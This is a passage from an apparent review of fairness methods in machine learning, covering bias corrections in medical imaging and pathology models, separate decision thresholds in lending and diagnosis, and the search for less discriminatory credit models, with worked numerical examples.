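Those networks were trained to recognise race, so the result shows what the images contain but not how a diagnostic model uses them. Mottez and her colleagues came closer to showing this by fitting a simple model to the features of a network trained only to find disease. The simple model predicted sex with an AUC of 0.93, whether the patient was over 70 with an AUC of 0.82, and race with an AUC of 0.77.

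If a researcher can predict race from a network's features, that does not prove that the diagnosis depends on race. Suppose the network produces two features, one that measures a shadow on the lung and one that measures bone density, and race correlates with bone density. If the disease score is 2 × shadow + 0 × bone density, the researcher could predict race from the bone density feature, but changing that feature would not change any diagnosis.

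A better test is to remove the suspect features and measure the effect. *Mitigating Algorithmic Bias in Cancer Site Classification Models* did this with a model that reads pathology reports and identifies where in the body a cancer started. Few of the features important for this task also helped to predict race. Deleting those that did changed an accuracy score by at most 1.1 percentage points among white, Black and Asian patients, and gaps between groups stayed about the same. Results for smaller groups varied more.

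Two experiments with images also suggest that gaps can shrink while a network keeps information about patients' groups. Mottez and her colleagues kept their network's features, including race information, and replaced only its final layer with a set of decision trees, and the gaps between racial groups narrowed. In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) compared adversarial training with its opposite, training a network to predict the patient's sex as well as the diagnosis. They report that both methods narrowed or closed sex gaps in some of the same settings.

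### Reported successes and controlled comparisons

*Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* (Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues, *JAMIA Open*, 2026) reviewed 35 studies of attempts to reduce bias in medical AI. About 85% reported an effective reduction, a figure that covers every type of correction, including new labels and reweighted data. Nine of the studies changed the training procedure, and all nine reported success.

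Controlled comparisons have been much less favourable. The MEDFAIR benchmark (Zong, Yang and Hospedales, 2022) tested eleven methods on several kinds of medical image and tuned each in the same way. According to Rocha and Krohling, the leading methods brought no substantial improvement in fairness over ordinary training. The same year, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues compared nine methods on chest X-rays, in the study for which a radiologist checked "no finding" labels. Methods designed to help the worst-off group did no better than balancing the data.

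The two bodies of evidence are compatible, because the 85% figure reflects what researchers reported about their own work. Gadhoumi and colleagues found no common definition of success across the studies, and none of the research teams had asked patients or doctors how large a reduction would matter. All 35 studies used past records, and none tested a correction in clinical use. The categories are also imprecise. The review lists the study of the health-cost algorithm among those with no observable effect, although retraining on a new label had cut the excess illness among Black patients by 84%. The search ended in November 2022, so the review does not cover more recent methods.

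Selective publication could account for many of the reported successes. Gadhoumi and colleagues suspect that researchers are more likely to publish positive results. Similar selection can happen within a study. If a method has no real effect, each attempt still has about a 50% chance of producing a smaller gap than ordinary training. A team that tries five independent settings and reports the best one has about a 97% chance (1 − 0.5⁵) of finding an apparent improvement.

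A weak baseline can make an ineffective method look good. Mottez and her colleagues report that their decision trees matched or beat adversarial training, reweighting and other methods that retrain the whole network. But they tuned the trees' settings on a score that subtracts the gaps by sex, age and race from overall performance, while the retrained network used a software library's default training configuration. Some of the trees' advantage may have come from this tuning. In *MIFR* (2026), a study of skin disease, the accuracy gap between skin tones was 6.9 percentage points with the base model, but 7.7 and 9.9 points with two earlier methods that other researchers had designed to narrow such gaps. A new method could therefore improve on both and still leave a wider gap than the base model.

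The choice of metric can also create or hide a gap. Mottez and her colleagues measured performance by the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises what share of flagged patients are true cases as the threshold changes. Unlike the AUC, it rises when a disease is more common, and random scores would give a value roughly equal to the disease's prevalence. Given the four conditions' prevalence in each racial group, random scores would produce an average gap of about 5.5 points. The researchers measured a gap of 8.7 points, so differences in prevalence may account for much of it.

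*Fairness-Aware Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Medical Glaucoma Diagnosis* (2025) penalises the largest difference in accuracy between groups, on the grounds that all patients deserve equally accurate diagnoses. But a model can be equally accurate for two groups and still miss far more disease in one of them. If 10% of a group has a disease, a model that calls everyone in it healthy is 90% accurate for that group. The same model could find most of the disease in a second group and also be 90% accurate there, so the penalty would not register a difference between the two.

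### Closing a gap by making results worse

Suppose a model finds 90 of 100 sick men and 80 of 100 sick women. Levelling down would close the gap by reducing the number of men found to 80, leaving ten more men untreated with no benefit to women. Suppose another version of the model finds 90 men and 88 women. A penalty on the gap alone favours the version that finds 80 of each, even though the other finds 18 more sick people. The ordinary loss term counteracts this, but a large enough penalty weight λ overrides it.

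Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that levelling down results from defining fairness only as equality between groups, because such a measure doesn't count whether anyone is helped. They would instead require a minimum level of performance for every group, which a developer can meet only by improving results for the groups below it. In the example, requiring the model to find at least 85% of disease in each group would rule out the 80–80 version.

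Levelling down also happens in practice. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues found that the methods that equalised performance across groups did so by making performance worse for every group. In *MIFR*, one version of the model with extra training terms cut the accuracy gap between skin tones from 6.9 to 2.7 percentage points, while overall accuracy fell from 93.1% to 90.4%. Whether the worse-served group benefited depends on the groups' relative sizes. If there were two groups and the worse-served one made up 10% of patients, its accuracy rose by about 1 point while the other group's fell by about 3. If the two groups were equally large, accuracy fell for both.

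The gap between groups can narrow mostly because the model improves for the groups with more errors, rather than because it gets worse for the others. In an example from Mottez and her colleagues, the share of cases of fluid around the lungs that the model missed fell from 15.9% to 14.9% among white women and from 15.4% to 14.3% among Black women, while it rose from 13.6% to 13.9% among Asian women. The largest gap narrowed from 2.3 to 1.0 percentage points, though changes this small could be due to chance.

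### Whether a correction survives at a new hospital

A hospital that buys a diagnostic model usually has different patients and scanners from the hospital that supplied the training data. Yang, Zhang and colleagues studied how this difference affects fairness in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (*Nature Medicine*, 2024). They trained some models on chest X-rays, skin photographs and retinal images with ordinary methods and others with several bias corrections, then tested the X-ray models on six collections from different countries.

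Within the original data, models whose features revealed more about patients' age, sex or race tended to have larger gaps, and removing that information narrowed the gaps with little loss of accuracy. This result is more favourable than MEDFAIR's, perhaps partly because the researchers looked for the best compromises among many trained models, while MEDFAIR tested whether any method was reliably better than ordinary training.

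The improvement often disappeared at a new hospital. A model with one of the smallest gaps in the original data could have one of the larger gaps elsewhere, so choosing the fairest model on local test results did not ensure fairness at other hospitals. The selection rule that transferred best was to choose the model whose features contained the least information about the patient's group. Adversarial removal of group information also gave smaller gaps at new hospitals, on average, than ordinary training.

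This result gives developers a reason to measure how much group information a model encodes, even though the model may not use that information. The information does no harm if the final layer ignores it, but if the layer uses it as a shortcut, it may improve predictions at one hospital and mislead at another. Choosing the model that encodes the least group information makes sense only among models of similar accuracy, because a model that gave every patient the same score would reveal nothing about race but would be useless for diagnosis.

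Other evidence on transfer is mixed. Mottez and her colleagues combined the decision trees with a method for choosing which images to learn from, and reported that this combination reduced bias the most, both on images from Stanford and on outside test images from the Boston hospital. Raumanns and colleagues tested their skin-lesion models on two outside collections, including one of smartphone photographs from Brazil, and found that both accuracy and the pattern of gaps changed notably.

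### Cancer slides and skin lesions

A 2024 study, described in Mass General Brigham's *Researchers Reduce Bias in Pathology AI Algorithms Using Foundation Models*, found that standard models for diagnosing cancer from microscope images of tissue performed differently across demographic groups. Replacing them with foundation models, which learn from much larger sets of images, partly closed the gaps.

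A team led by Kun-Hsing Yu at Harvard Medical School developed a correction called FAIR-Path, published in *Cell Reports Medicine* in December 2025. According to Caruso's *Researchers Discover Bias in AI Models That Analyze Pathology Samples*, the team tested four pathology models on slides from 20 types of cancer and found gaps by race, gender or age in about 29% of diagnostic tasks. For example, the models had trouble distinguishing types of lung cancer in African American and male patients, and types of breast cancer in younger patients.

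The team identified three causes of the disparities. Some groups had supplied fewer slides. Some cancers are less common in certain groups, and the models could be worse at recognising those cancers in those groups even when the numbers of slides were similar. The models also used traces of genetic mutations to identify the cancer type, which works less well in groups where those mutations are rare.

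FAIR-Path uses contrastive learning, which adds a term to the training objective that compares slides with one another. The term rewards the model for producing similar features for slides of the same cancer and different features for slides of different cancers, while giving less weight to differences between demographic groups. Unlike a penalty on error rates, this term also trains the model to separate the cancers more clearly, so it could narrow a gap between groups without worsening results for the group that does better.

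Caruso reports that FAIR-Path reduced the disparities by around 88%, while *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* describes the reduction as up to 88.5%. The difference matters because an average reduction of 88% would be much more impressive than a best case. The figure could also mean that 88% of the gaps were no longer detectable, which can happen even when they have shrunk only a little. The result is promising, but a hospital would need to know how many more cancers the corrected models found in each group.

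In the skin-lesion study, Raumanns and colleagues built seven training sets, ranging from all male to all female, and tested every model on equal numbers of men and women. Adversarial training narrowed or closed the gap between the sexes when the training data were balanced or mostly female, but it made little difference when they were mostly male. Patients aged 50 or under always got the most accurate results, even when most of the training images came from older people. The researchers ran no significance tests because they had only five runs of each combination.

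One result suggests that something other than the removal of sex information affected the adversarial model's performance. When trained only on women, the ordinary model did better on women, while the adversarial model did equally well on both sexes. An adversary trained only on women cannot learn to tell them from men, so it cannot have trained the predictor to remove the difference. The two models also ran on different software, and the adversarial model used settings tuned for the ordinary one. Either could have affected the comparison.

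In *Intersectional Fairness in Vision-Language Models for Medical Image Disease Classification*, Zhang, Dunn and colleagues (2025) penalise differences between groups in the model's certainty rather than its error rates. The model matches each image with written diagnoses, and its certainty is the margin by which the correct diagnosis fits better than the best wrong one. The penalty compares the whole distribution of these margins between every pair of groups, so it applies when one group has more borderline diagnoses, even if the average margins are the same. The study appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in August 2026, according to Yesil Science's *New Algorithm Cuts Missed Diagnosis Gaps* (2026).

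The researchers tested the method on about 2,000 images of skin lesions, dividing patients into six groups by sex and age. The gap in the table is the difference between the highest and lowest share of cancers found in any group.

| Training method | AUC | Largest gap in cancers found |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.94 | 50 points |
| GroupDRO | 0.92 | 46 points |
| Adversarial | 0.96 | 42 points |
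| Resampling | 0.96 | 31 points |
| Reweighting | 0.97 | 28 points |
| Adversarial, allowing for the diagnosis | 0.97 | 27 points |
| Certainty penalty | 0.97 | 26 points |

The certainty penalty roughly halved the gap, but reweighting, a much simpler method, did almost as well. The 2-point difference between them means little because the test images included only 13 cancers in women aged 40 or under and 8 in men of that age. One more missed cancer among the young men would raise their miss rate by 12.5 points.

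The paper's counts of missed cancers also imply a smaller improvement than its table shows. With ordinary training, the model missed 5 of 13 cancers in the youngest women and 6 of 55 in women aged 41 to 60, a gap of 28 points. With the certainty penalty, the widest gap was 20 points, between 2 of 8 in the youngest men and 3 of 55 in women aged 41 to 60. The total improved more clearly, from 64 missed cancers out of 379 to 46. The model missed fewer cancers in every group, so the gap did not narrow by making results worse for some patients.

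On a separate collection of about 12,000 images, the certainty penalty reduced the gap from 23 points to 15 and lowered the AUC from 0.77 to 0.76, compared with ordinary training. The researchers made no other comparison on this collection, so it is unclear whether reweighting would have transferred equally well. Changing the collection had a larger effect than the correction did, as the ordinary model's gap fell from 50 points to 23, but both models became far less accurate.

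The penalty may be less precise than it looks because it pools healthy and sick patients. Only 6% of the lesions in the youngest women were malignant, compared with 38% in men over 60. Overall certainty for the young women therefore depends mostly on harmless moles, and a model could equalize it across groups while its predictions for the young women's cancers remained uncertain.

In a second test, on glaucoma, the researchers report that the gap across eight groups defined by age, sex and race fell from 41 to 31 points. An earlier method that penalised differences by each characteristic in turn widened the gap to 66 points, which shows that correcting for each one separately can leave people with certain combinations of them worse off. The counts of missed cases are again less favourable. With the certainty penalty, the model missed 521 of 721 glaucoma cases, down from 549 with ordinary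 training, but the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups, calculated from those counts, rose from 30 to 32 points.

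## Setting different decision thresholds for different groups

A hospital or lender that cannot retrain its model can still apply a different score threshold to each group. It doesn't need the training data or the model's code. But unlike with reweighing or a training penalty, it must know each person's group when it makes the decision.

### Choosing thresholds from ROC curves

The standard method for choosing the thresholds comes from the paper by Hardt and colleagues that proposed equal opportunity. The method uses a finished score and past records of people's groups and outcomes. For each group, a lender tries every threshold and plots the share of future defaulters it would approve (horizontal axis) against the share of good borrowers it would approve (vertical axis). The points form the group's ROC curve, and the area under the curve is the AUC.

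To satisfy equal opportunity, the lender picks one approval rate for borrowers who would repay, such as 80%, and finds the threshold that produces this rate in each group. It can repeat this for other rates and keep the most profitable one.

Equalized odds also requires the same horizontal position, so the lender needs a point that it can reach in both groups. The curves may meet only at the corners, where the lender approves nobody or everybody. Hardt and his co-authors solve this by making some decisions at random. Suppose one threshold in group B approves 80% of good borrowers and 40% of defaulters. The score is more informative in group A, where a threshold that approves 80% of good borrowers lets in only 30% of defaulters. The lender can match the two groups in three steps:

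1. It sets a stricter threshold for group A, which approves 75% of good borrowers and 25% of defaulters.
2. It approves one in five of group A's remaining applicants at random.
3. The lottery adds a fifth of the other good borrowers (5 points) and a fifth of the other defaulters (15 points), so the totals are 80% and 40%, as in group B.

The lender discards useful information about group A and makes more bad loans as a result. Hardt and colleagues prove that if the original score is close to the best possible, the adjusted decisions are close to the best possible among those that meet the chosen fairness definition. They still recommend investing in better inputs and more data first, and adjusting thresholds only when that is no longer possible.

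"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" (2016) tested several rules for setting thresholds for Asian, Black, Hispanic and white borrowers, using 301,536 US credit scores from 2003. It assumed that a lender profits from lending to anyone whose risk of default is below 18%, which makes a bad loan about 4.6 times as costly as refusing a good borrower.

| Rule | Share of the maximum possible profit |
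|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

With one threshold, among people who would have repaid, Black people were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people. Demographic parity reversed this gap. Equalized odds made loans slightly harder to get than equal opportunity did for people in every group who would have repaid, because it kept the lender from classifying any group more accurately than the group whose scores were least informative. The percentages are better for comparing the rules than for predicting a real lender's profit, because the researchers counted anyone who fell 90 days behind on any account as a defaulter. At the score where 18% of people fell that far behind, only about 2% defaulted on a given new loan.

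### What a lower cut-off costs the lender

Suppose a lender's single cut-off approves 80% of creditworthy applicants in group A but only 110 of 200 (55%) in group B. The lender lowers the cut-off for group B until it approves 160 of the 200, or 80%. It also approves 20 more people who will default. If a good loan earns $400 and a default loses $2,000, the change in profit is

50 × $400 − 20 × $2,000 = −$20,000

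Each additional good borrower the lender approves costs it $400. It would break even if it lost $1,000 per default, because the 20 defaults would then cost $20,000, the same amount it earns on the new good loans. A lender that recovers more after a default, for example by repossessing a car, can therefore close the same gap at a lower cost.

US law bars cut-offs based on race. In *One Threshold Doesn’t Fit All* (2022), Meursault, Moulton and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia instead tested separate cut-offs for low- and moderate-income neighbourhoods, defined as those with a median income below 80% of the surrounding area's. They considered it unclear whether lenders could lawfully use those cut-offs either. They used US credit files from 2000 to 2021 to predict who would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years.

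In the most recent data used to set the cut-offs, a single cut-off approved 85% of creditworthy people in lower-income neighbourhoods and 91% in others. The researchers lowered the cut-off for lower-income neighbourhoods until the two shares matched, and left the other cut-off alone so that nobody lost a loan. They measured profit by an index that adds 1 for each good loan and subtracts 4 for each default. On later data, closing the gap reduced this index by about 0.6%.

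The study's other figures are hard to reconcile with this loss. For every 1,000 people in lower-income neighbourhoods, the lower cut-off approved 96 more good borrowers (682, up from 586) and 18 more defaulters (41, up from 23). The study weights each defaulter four times as heavily as a good borrower, so these changes would raise profit (96 − 4 × 18 = +24). The cost of closing the gap therefore looks small, but its exact size is uncertain.

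Meursault and colleagues also combined separate cut-offs with a better model. With logistic regression and one cut-off, the lender scored just under 990 out of a maximum of 1,000, and the gap in approvals of creditworthy people was 7 percentage points. With a machine learning model and separate cut-offs, it scored just under 995 and the gap disappeared. A lender that made both changes could thus become fairer and more profitable. But it would earn slightly more using the new model with a single cut-off, so closing the gap would still mean giving up some profit. The Philadelphia Fed's *Advancing Fairness in Lending Through Machine Learning* likewise concludes that better models reduce the costs without eliminating them.

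These results assume that people would repay a new loan as reliably as they repay their existing debts. The data also combine many lenders' customers, so the trade-off at any one lender could differ.

### Profits under eight corrections

Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann (2021), in *Fairness in Credit Scoring*, found much higher costs when they tested eight corrections on seven credit datasets of 1,000 to 307,511 applicants. They compared applicants under 25 with older ones, so their results may not carry over to race or sex. The table gives average changes relative to an ordinary model. The error gap is the average of two differences between the age groups, one in the share of good borrowers refused and the other in the share of defaulters approved.

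| Correction | Change in profit | Change in error gap |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for predictions that reveal age group | −4.3% | 9.4% smaller |
| Fairness constraint during training | −7.3% | 20.9% larger |
| Altering inputs to hide age group | −10.6% | 4.5% smaller |
| Adversarial training | −13.9% | 3.0% smaller |
| Reweighing | −23.0% | 61.2% smaller |
| Recalibrating scores for each group | −27.0% | 108.5% larger |
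| Reject option | −30.7% | 74.6% smaller |
| Equalized-odds thresholds | −59.7% | 11.1% larger |

The reject option also sets separate thresholds. If the ordinary cut-off is a 50% chance of repayment, the lender might approve young applicants above 45% but older applicants only above 55%. The reject option narrowed the error gap more than any other correction, but it reduced profit by almost a third.

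The method from Hardt and colleagues produced the lowest profit and widened the gap it was meant to close. This may be partly because some groups were small. In some datasets, applicants under 25 made up only 2% to 4% of the data, and Kozodoi and colleagues set the thresholds on one part of the data and tested them on another. Thresholds that equalize error rates in a small sample may not do so for new applicants.

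Bringing the error gap below 0.2, or 20 percentage points, reduced profit by an average of 4.9%, while eliminating it reduced profit by more than 35%. The researchers conclude that lenders can reduce discrimination to a reasonable level at relatively low cost, but many people would not consider a gap of almost 20 percentage points reasonable. The researchers calculated these costs from the models that did best on the test data, so a lender choosing a model in advance would probably lose more profit.

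### How extra loans affect later credit scores

Lending to more people in a group can hurt that group if many of them default, because a default lowers a borrower's score and makes the next loan harder to get. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, worked out when this happens. In their simulation, repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. If p is the borrower's chance of repaying, the expected change is

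75 × p − 150 × (1 − p)

The expected change in a borrower's credit score is positive when the probability of repayment is above two-thirds. A lender that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan expects to make money only when that probability is above 80%. It therefore refuses some people whose scores would probably rise if they got the loan.

In a hypothetical group of 100 applicants, 20 have a 90% chance of repaying, 20 have a 75% chance and 60 have a 50% chance. The lender approves the safest applicants first, and refused applicants' scores stay the same.

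| Applicants approved | Average change in the group's scores |
|---|---|
| 20 (the most profitable choice) | +10.5 |
| 40 | +14.25 |
| 50 | +10.5 |
| 78 | 0 |
| 100 | −8.25 |

A fairness rule that raises approvals from 20 to below 50 leaves the group better off than profit-seeking alone would. At 50, the group's average score is the same as it would be under profit-seeking alone. Between 50 and 78, the average still rises, but by less than it would have without the rule. At 78, the loans leave the average unchanged, and above 78 they lower it.

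The number of people a lender approves under a fairness rule depends partly on the groups' sizes. To equalize approval rates under demographic parity, the lender can either approve more people from the disadvantaged group or turn away profitable customers from the other. When the disadvantaged group is small, approving more of its members costs the lender less, so its approval rate rises close to the other group's original rate. If too many of these borrowers default, the smaller group's average credit score falls.

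Equal opportunity is often more cautious, but it can also do harm. It can reduce a disadvantaged group's approvals if the lender was already approving a larger share of that group's good borrowers than of other groups'. This can happen when the group contains both very safe and very risky applicants. Liu and colleagues therefore find that neither rule is better in general. Both are more likely to help when the lender underestimates a group's ability to repay, because it then approves too few of the group's members without the rule.

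The researchers tested the model on the 2003 credit scores of Black and white borrowers. Demographic parity lowered Black borrowers' average score when a default cost the lender four times what a good loan earned. When a default cost ten times what a good loan earned, the lender was more cautious and stopped making extra loans before they lowered the average. Equal opportunity did not lower the average in either case.

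Additional lending can also benefit borrowers as a group while losing the lender money. In the example with the $20,000 loss, 50 of the 70 additional borrowers (71%) repay. By Liu and colleagues' figures, group B gains a total of 50 × 75 − 20 × 150 = 750 points, although the lender loses money.

Liu and colleagues suggest that a lender could maximise the disadvantaged group's average score, subject to a limit on lost profit. In the group of 100, it would approve 40 people if it could afford to. This approach requires knowing how loans affect borrowers, and the figures of 75 and 150 points are only assumptions. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) offers a method that learns from observed consequences instead of assuming a formula for them. A credit score is a narrow measure of welfare, since it leaves out what a borrower did with the money. The average score can also rise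 while the people who defaulted are much worse off.

### Missed disease and false alarms

In diagnosis, a lower threshold finds more disease but causes more false alarms. Separate thresholds can fully correct a disparity if the model ranks patients equally well in both groups but gives one group lower scores. For example, if women's scores run 0.1 below men's among both the sick and the healthy, lowering the women's threshold by 0.1 equalizes the rates of missed disease and false alarms. Most of the chest X-ray models that Lotfinia and colleagues tested on the Boston collection had unequal false alarm rates but no significant gap in AUC, so separate thresholds might have helped.

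Changing the threshold doesn't improve a model's ability to distinguish sick women from healthy ones. Suppose a model finds 90% of cases in men and 70% in women, and falsely flags 10% of healthy people of each sex. Suppose also that lowering the threshold for women enough to find 90% of their cases would flag 35% of healthy women. The test would then find the same share of cases in both sexes but would still be less accurate for women. Among 1,000 women, 100 of them sick, the lower threshold would find 20 more cases and flag 225 more healthy women, or about 11 for each additional case. That is worthwhile only if missing a case does more than about 11 times as much harm as a false alarm.

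The best threshold for giving a treatment depends on the treatment's benefits and harms. When the right threshold is uncertain or varies between patients, *The continuous net benefit* (2024) suggests calculating a model's net benefit across a range of thresholds.

Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, agree with Corbett-Davies and Goel that a single threshold is best for every group if the scores are calibrated in each one and treatment has the same benefits and harms for everyone. If the scores are miscalibrated, however, separate thresholds can apply the same standard to everyone. Suppose doctors want to treat patients whose risk is at least 10%, and men's scores are accurate, but women who score 13% have a real risk of 10%. Doctors would then apply the same standard by treating men who score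 at least 10% and women who score at least 13%.

The researchers tested their argument on models that estimate ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke to guide treatment with statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. They grouped patients by race, ethnicity, sex and conditions such as diabetes, and compared ordinary training with methods that penalise gaps between groups or focus on the worst-off group. Even where error rates differed between groups, these fairness methods typically gave no group a greater net benefit than ordinary training followed by a threshold chosen for its effect on patients.

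Pfohl and colleagues assume that the recorded outcomes are equally accurate in every group, that statins reduce everyone's risk by the same proportion, and that there is enough treatment for everyone who should have it. Label bias could undermine their conclusion because it would violate the first assumption.

The case for separate thresholds is stronger when treatment is scarce. *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) points out that a hospital with limited capacity has to set its threshold above the clinically best level, but can set it closer to that level for the group that benefits least from the model. Suppose scans are worthwhile above a 2% risk, but a hospital has only enough for patients above 4%. If it scans someone from the worst-served group with a 3.2% risk instead of someone else with a 4.2% risk, the benefit, measured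 as the risk above 2%, falls from 2.2 percentage points to 1.2. The worst-served group gains, but patients as a whole lose.

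## Searching for an equally accurate credit model with a smaller disparity

A US lender may not use race or sex as an input or set different cut-offs by race, but it can usually choose among several models. Many models can predict repayment about equally well and still lead to different approvals, which computer scientists call model multiplicity. If one of them has a smaller disparity than the current model and serves the lender's purpose about as well, lawyers call it a less discriminatory alternative.

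### Why equally accurate models approve different people

Two models trained on the same credit files can make mistakes on different applicants, because developers may choose different inputs and settings and because training is partly random, for example in the order in which records are processed.

Suppose a lender has 100 applicants from group A, of whom 80 would repay, and 100 from group B, of whom 70 would repay. It compares two models.

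| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Good borrowers refused (A / B) | 5 / 15 | 12 / 8 |
| Defaulters approved (A / B) | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 |
| Total approved (A / B) | 85 / 65 | 78 / 72 |
| Adverse impact ratio | 0.76 | 0.92 |

Both models refuse 20 good borrowers and approve 20 defaulters, so the lender earns the same from either if all its loans are alike. Model 2 has a much smaller disparity. It approves seven more good borrowers in group B than Model 1 does, but refuses seven more in group A.

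Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, measured how much models vary when a developer retrains them. They used three datasets and three common types of model, and trained 5,000 models on each sample of 3,000 people. The gap in approval rates between white and other people often varied by about 20% between the best and worst models, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5%. None of the datasets recorded loan repayment. The models predicted income, employment or whether a lender had granted a mortgage, so the results may not carry over to models that predict default. The researchers also expect less variation with the much larger datasets that lenders use.

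### How a lender searches

A typical search has five steps:

1. The lender divides its past loans into three sets, for training, choosing and final testing.
2. It trains many candidate models on the first set, varying the inputs, the settings or the random sample. It may also use a joint objective that rewards both accuracy and a smaller disparity.
3. It measures each candidate's accuracy and adverse impact ratio on the second set and plots one against the other.
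4. It discards candidates whose accuracy is too low and picks the one with the highest ratio from the rest.
5. It checks that choice on the third set, which played no part in the search.

The table shows five hypothetical candidates.

| Candidate | AUC | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Current model | 0.780 | 0.74 |
| Retrained on a different random sample | 0.780 | 0.77 |
| Trained without length of credit history | 0.774 | 0.76 |
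| Trained with new settings | 0.775 | 0.83 |
| Trained with a joint objective | 0.760 | 0.91 |

The model without length of credit history is a poor choice, because two others are more accurate and have a smaller disparity. Among the rest, the best choice is the retrained model for a lender that accepts no loss of accuracy, the model with new settings for one that accepts a 1% loss, and the model with the joint objective for one that accepts a 3% loss.

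A lender can also look for the variables that contribute to a disparity. Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin (2022), in *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models*, first test whether a gap between groups is larger than chance would explain. They then give every applicant the same value for one variable and repeat the test. If the gap is no longer significant, that variable is a likely cause, and the lender can try removing or changing it.

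In *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025) propose comparing different families of model, such as decision trees and logistic regression, before fine-tuning any one of them. They argue that this "horizontal" search suits organisations with few resources. Using mortgage records from 2021, they weigh wider access to loans against harm to minority borrowers. They regard standard fairness metrics as useful but insufficient for choosing a model.

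Like reweighing, a search requires data on applicants' groups only while the lender is developing the model. The finished model gives two applicants with identical files the same decision whatever their race. This is the main legal difference between it and the group-aware model that best predicted default in the audit of an online lender.

### When to stop searching

Hays and colleagues offer a rule for when a lender can stop retraining its model in search of a smaller disparity. If a lender has trained t models with the same random procedure and trains one more, each of the t + 1 models is equally likely to be the best. The chance that the new model beats all the earlier ones is therefore 1/(t + 1), or 1.6% after 60 models.

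That is an average over many searches, and one lender's first 60 models may have been unusually bad. The rule therefore uses a more cautious upper limit on the chance of improvement, which holds with 95% confidence whenever the lender stops:

p = 1 − ((t − 1)/0.05 + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))

After 60 models, p is about 11%. If the smallest gap so far is 5 percentage points, the next model can reduce it by at most 5 points, so the expected improvement is at most 0.11 × 5, or about 0.6 points. The lender stops when the expected improvement is too small to justify the cost of another model, and can show the calculation to a court.

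The rule is cautious, and in the experiments it often led to training tens of models more than necessary. After about 60 models, the actual gain from each new one had fallen to hundredths of a percent. Training cost about $0.00004 per model, but a lender with millions of detailed credit files would pay far more.

### Gains that vanish on new data

When a lender compares many models, the smallest measured disparity is partly due to chance. Suppose 100 models all have a true approval gap of 10 points, and measuring it on a limited sample adds a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The lowest of the 100 measurements will typically be about 7.5 points. A lender that chose the model with that measurement would expect a 2.5-point improvement, but the true gap would still be 10 points.

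In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) tested how much of the improvement remains on new data. They retrained models on random samples of the training data, chose the one with the smallest gap among up to 100, and measured its gap on data not used in the search. On a large dataset for predicting income, the chosen model's gap was smaller than the average by 4.5 points for decision trees, 1.7 points for logistic regression and 1.0 point for random forests. The random forests also became slightly more useful by the researchers' measure, while logistic regression became less useful. On German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 borrowers, no method significantly reduced the gap.

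The search also rarely found the best model in the smaller dataset, German Credit. The model it chose had the smallest gap on new data less than 2% of the time, compared with 1% for picking one of the 100 models at random. Laufer and colleagues therefore warn against punishing a lender for considering and rejecting a model that later proves less discriminatory.

### Proving that a better model exists

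Random retraining cannot show that no better model exists. Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, developed a method that can, for linear models, which add up weighted inputs and compare the total with a cut-off. It solves this problem:

minimise the gap in wrongful refusal rates between groups, while keeping the overall wrongful refusal rate and the share of defaulters approved no higher than the current model's

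Separate limits on the two kinds of error stop the new model from keeping its overall accuracy by replacing a few wrongful refusals with expensive bad loans. The software rules out whole sets of possible weights at a time. It returns the best model it has found and a lower bound, meaning that no linear model can have a smaller gap on those data. For example, the current model might have a gap of 12 points, the best model found a gap of 5, and the lower bound might be 4. The lender could then reduce the gap to 5, but no linear model could bring it below 4. If the lower bound is close to 12, the lender has evidence that no linear model would help much, though a more complex model or new inputs might.

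Gillis and colleagues ran 18 audits, using three datasets, two types of current model and three lending scenarios. They measured the gap between men and women, or between people with thin credit files and others, and found a model with a smaller gap in every audit. In 14 audits, the software proved within an hour that no linear model could do better.

The gap was still narrower on new data in 15 of the 18 audits, but error rates often exceeded their limits. In one audit of home-equity borrowers, the gap between thin-file applicants and others fell from 10.2 to 2.3 points on new data, while the share of defaulters approved rose from 11.6% to 12.6%. In the corresponding German Credit audit, that share rose from 34% to 62%, although the new model had met the limit on the data used to find it. According to the published figures, only two of the 18 new models narrowed the gap on new data without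 raising either error rate. A search over every possible linear model can easily find one that fits a small sample by chance.

### What a plaintiff could prove

The same weakness makes it hard for a court to judge a proposed alternative. Laufer and colleagues show that someone who already has the data can always produce a model that looks better. For example, a rule could approve exactly those past applicants who repaid and every recent applicant. It would be perfectly accurate on the old data and have no approval gap on the new data, but no lender could use it. A complex neural network can do much the same thing less obviously.

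Developers normally detect overfitted models by testing them on fresh data, but by the time of a lawsuit both sides may have seen all the available data. Laufer and colleagues would therefore ask whether a court can reasonably expect the alternative model to be as accurate as the lender's and less discriminatory in future. A simple model of the same type as the lender's would be more convincing than a complicated one that fits the available data perfectly.

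They also examine two defences a lender might raise. One is that groups with different repayment rates make a trade-off between accuracy and equal approvals unavoidable. Let a model's usefulness, U, be the share of good borrowers it approves minus λ times the share of defaulters it approves, where λ sets how much bad loans count. Decisions with equal approval rates can be at least as useful as the current model's whenever its U is no higher than

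U* = 1 − min(n₁/n₊, λ × n₂/n₋) × (r₁ − r₂)

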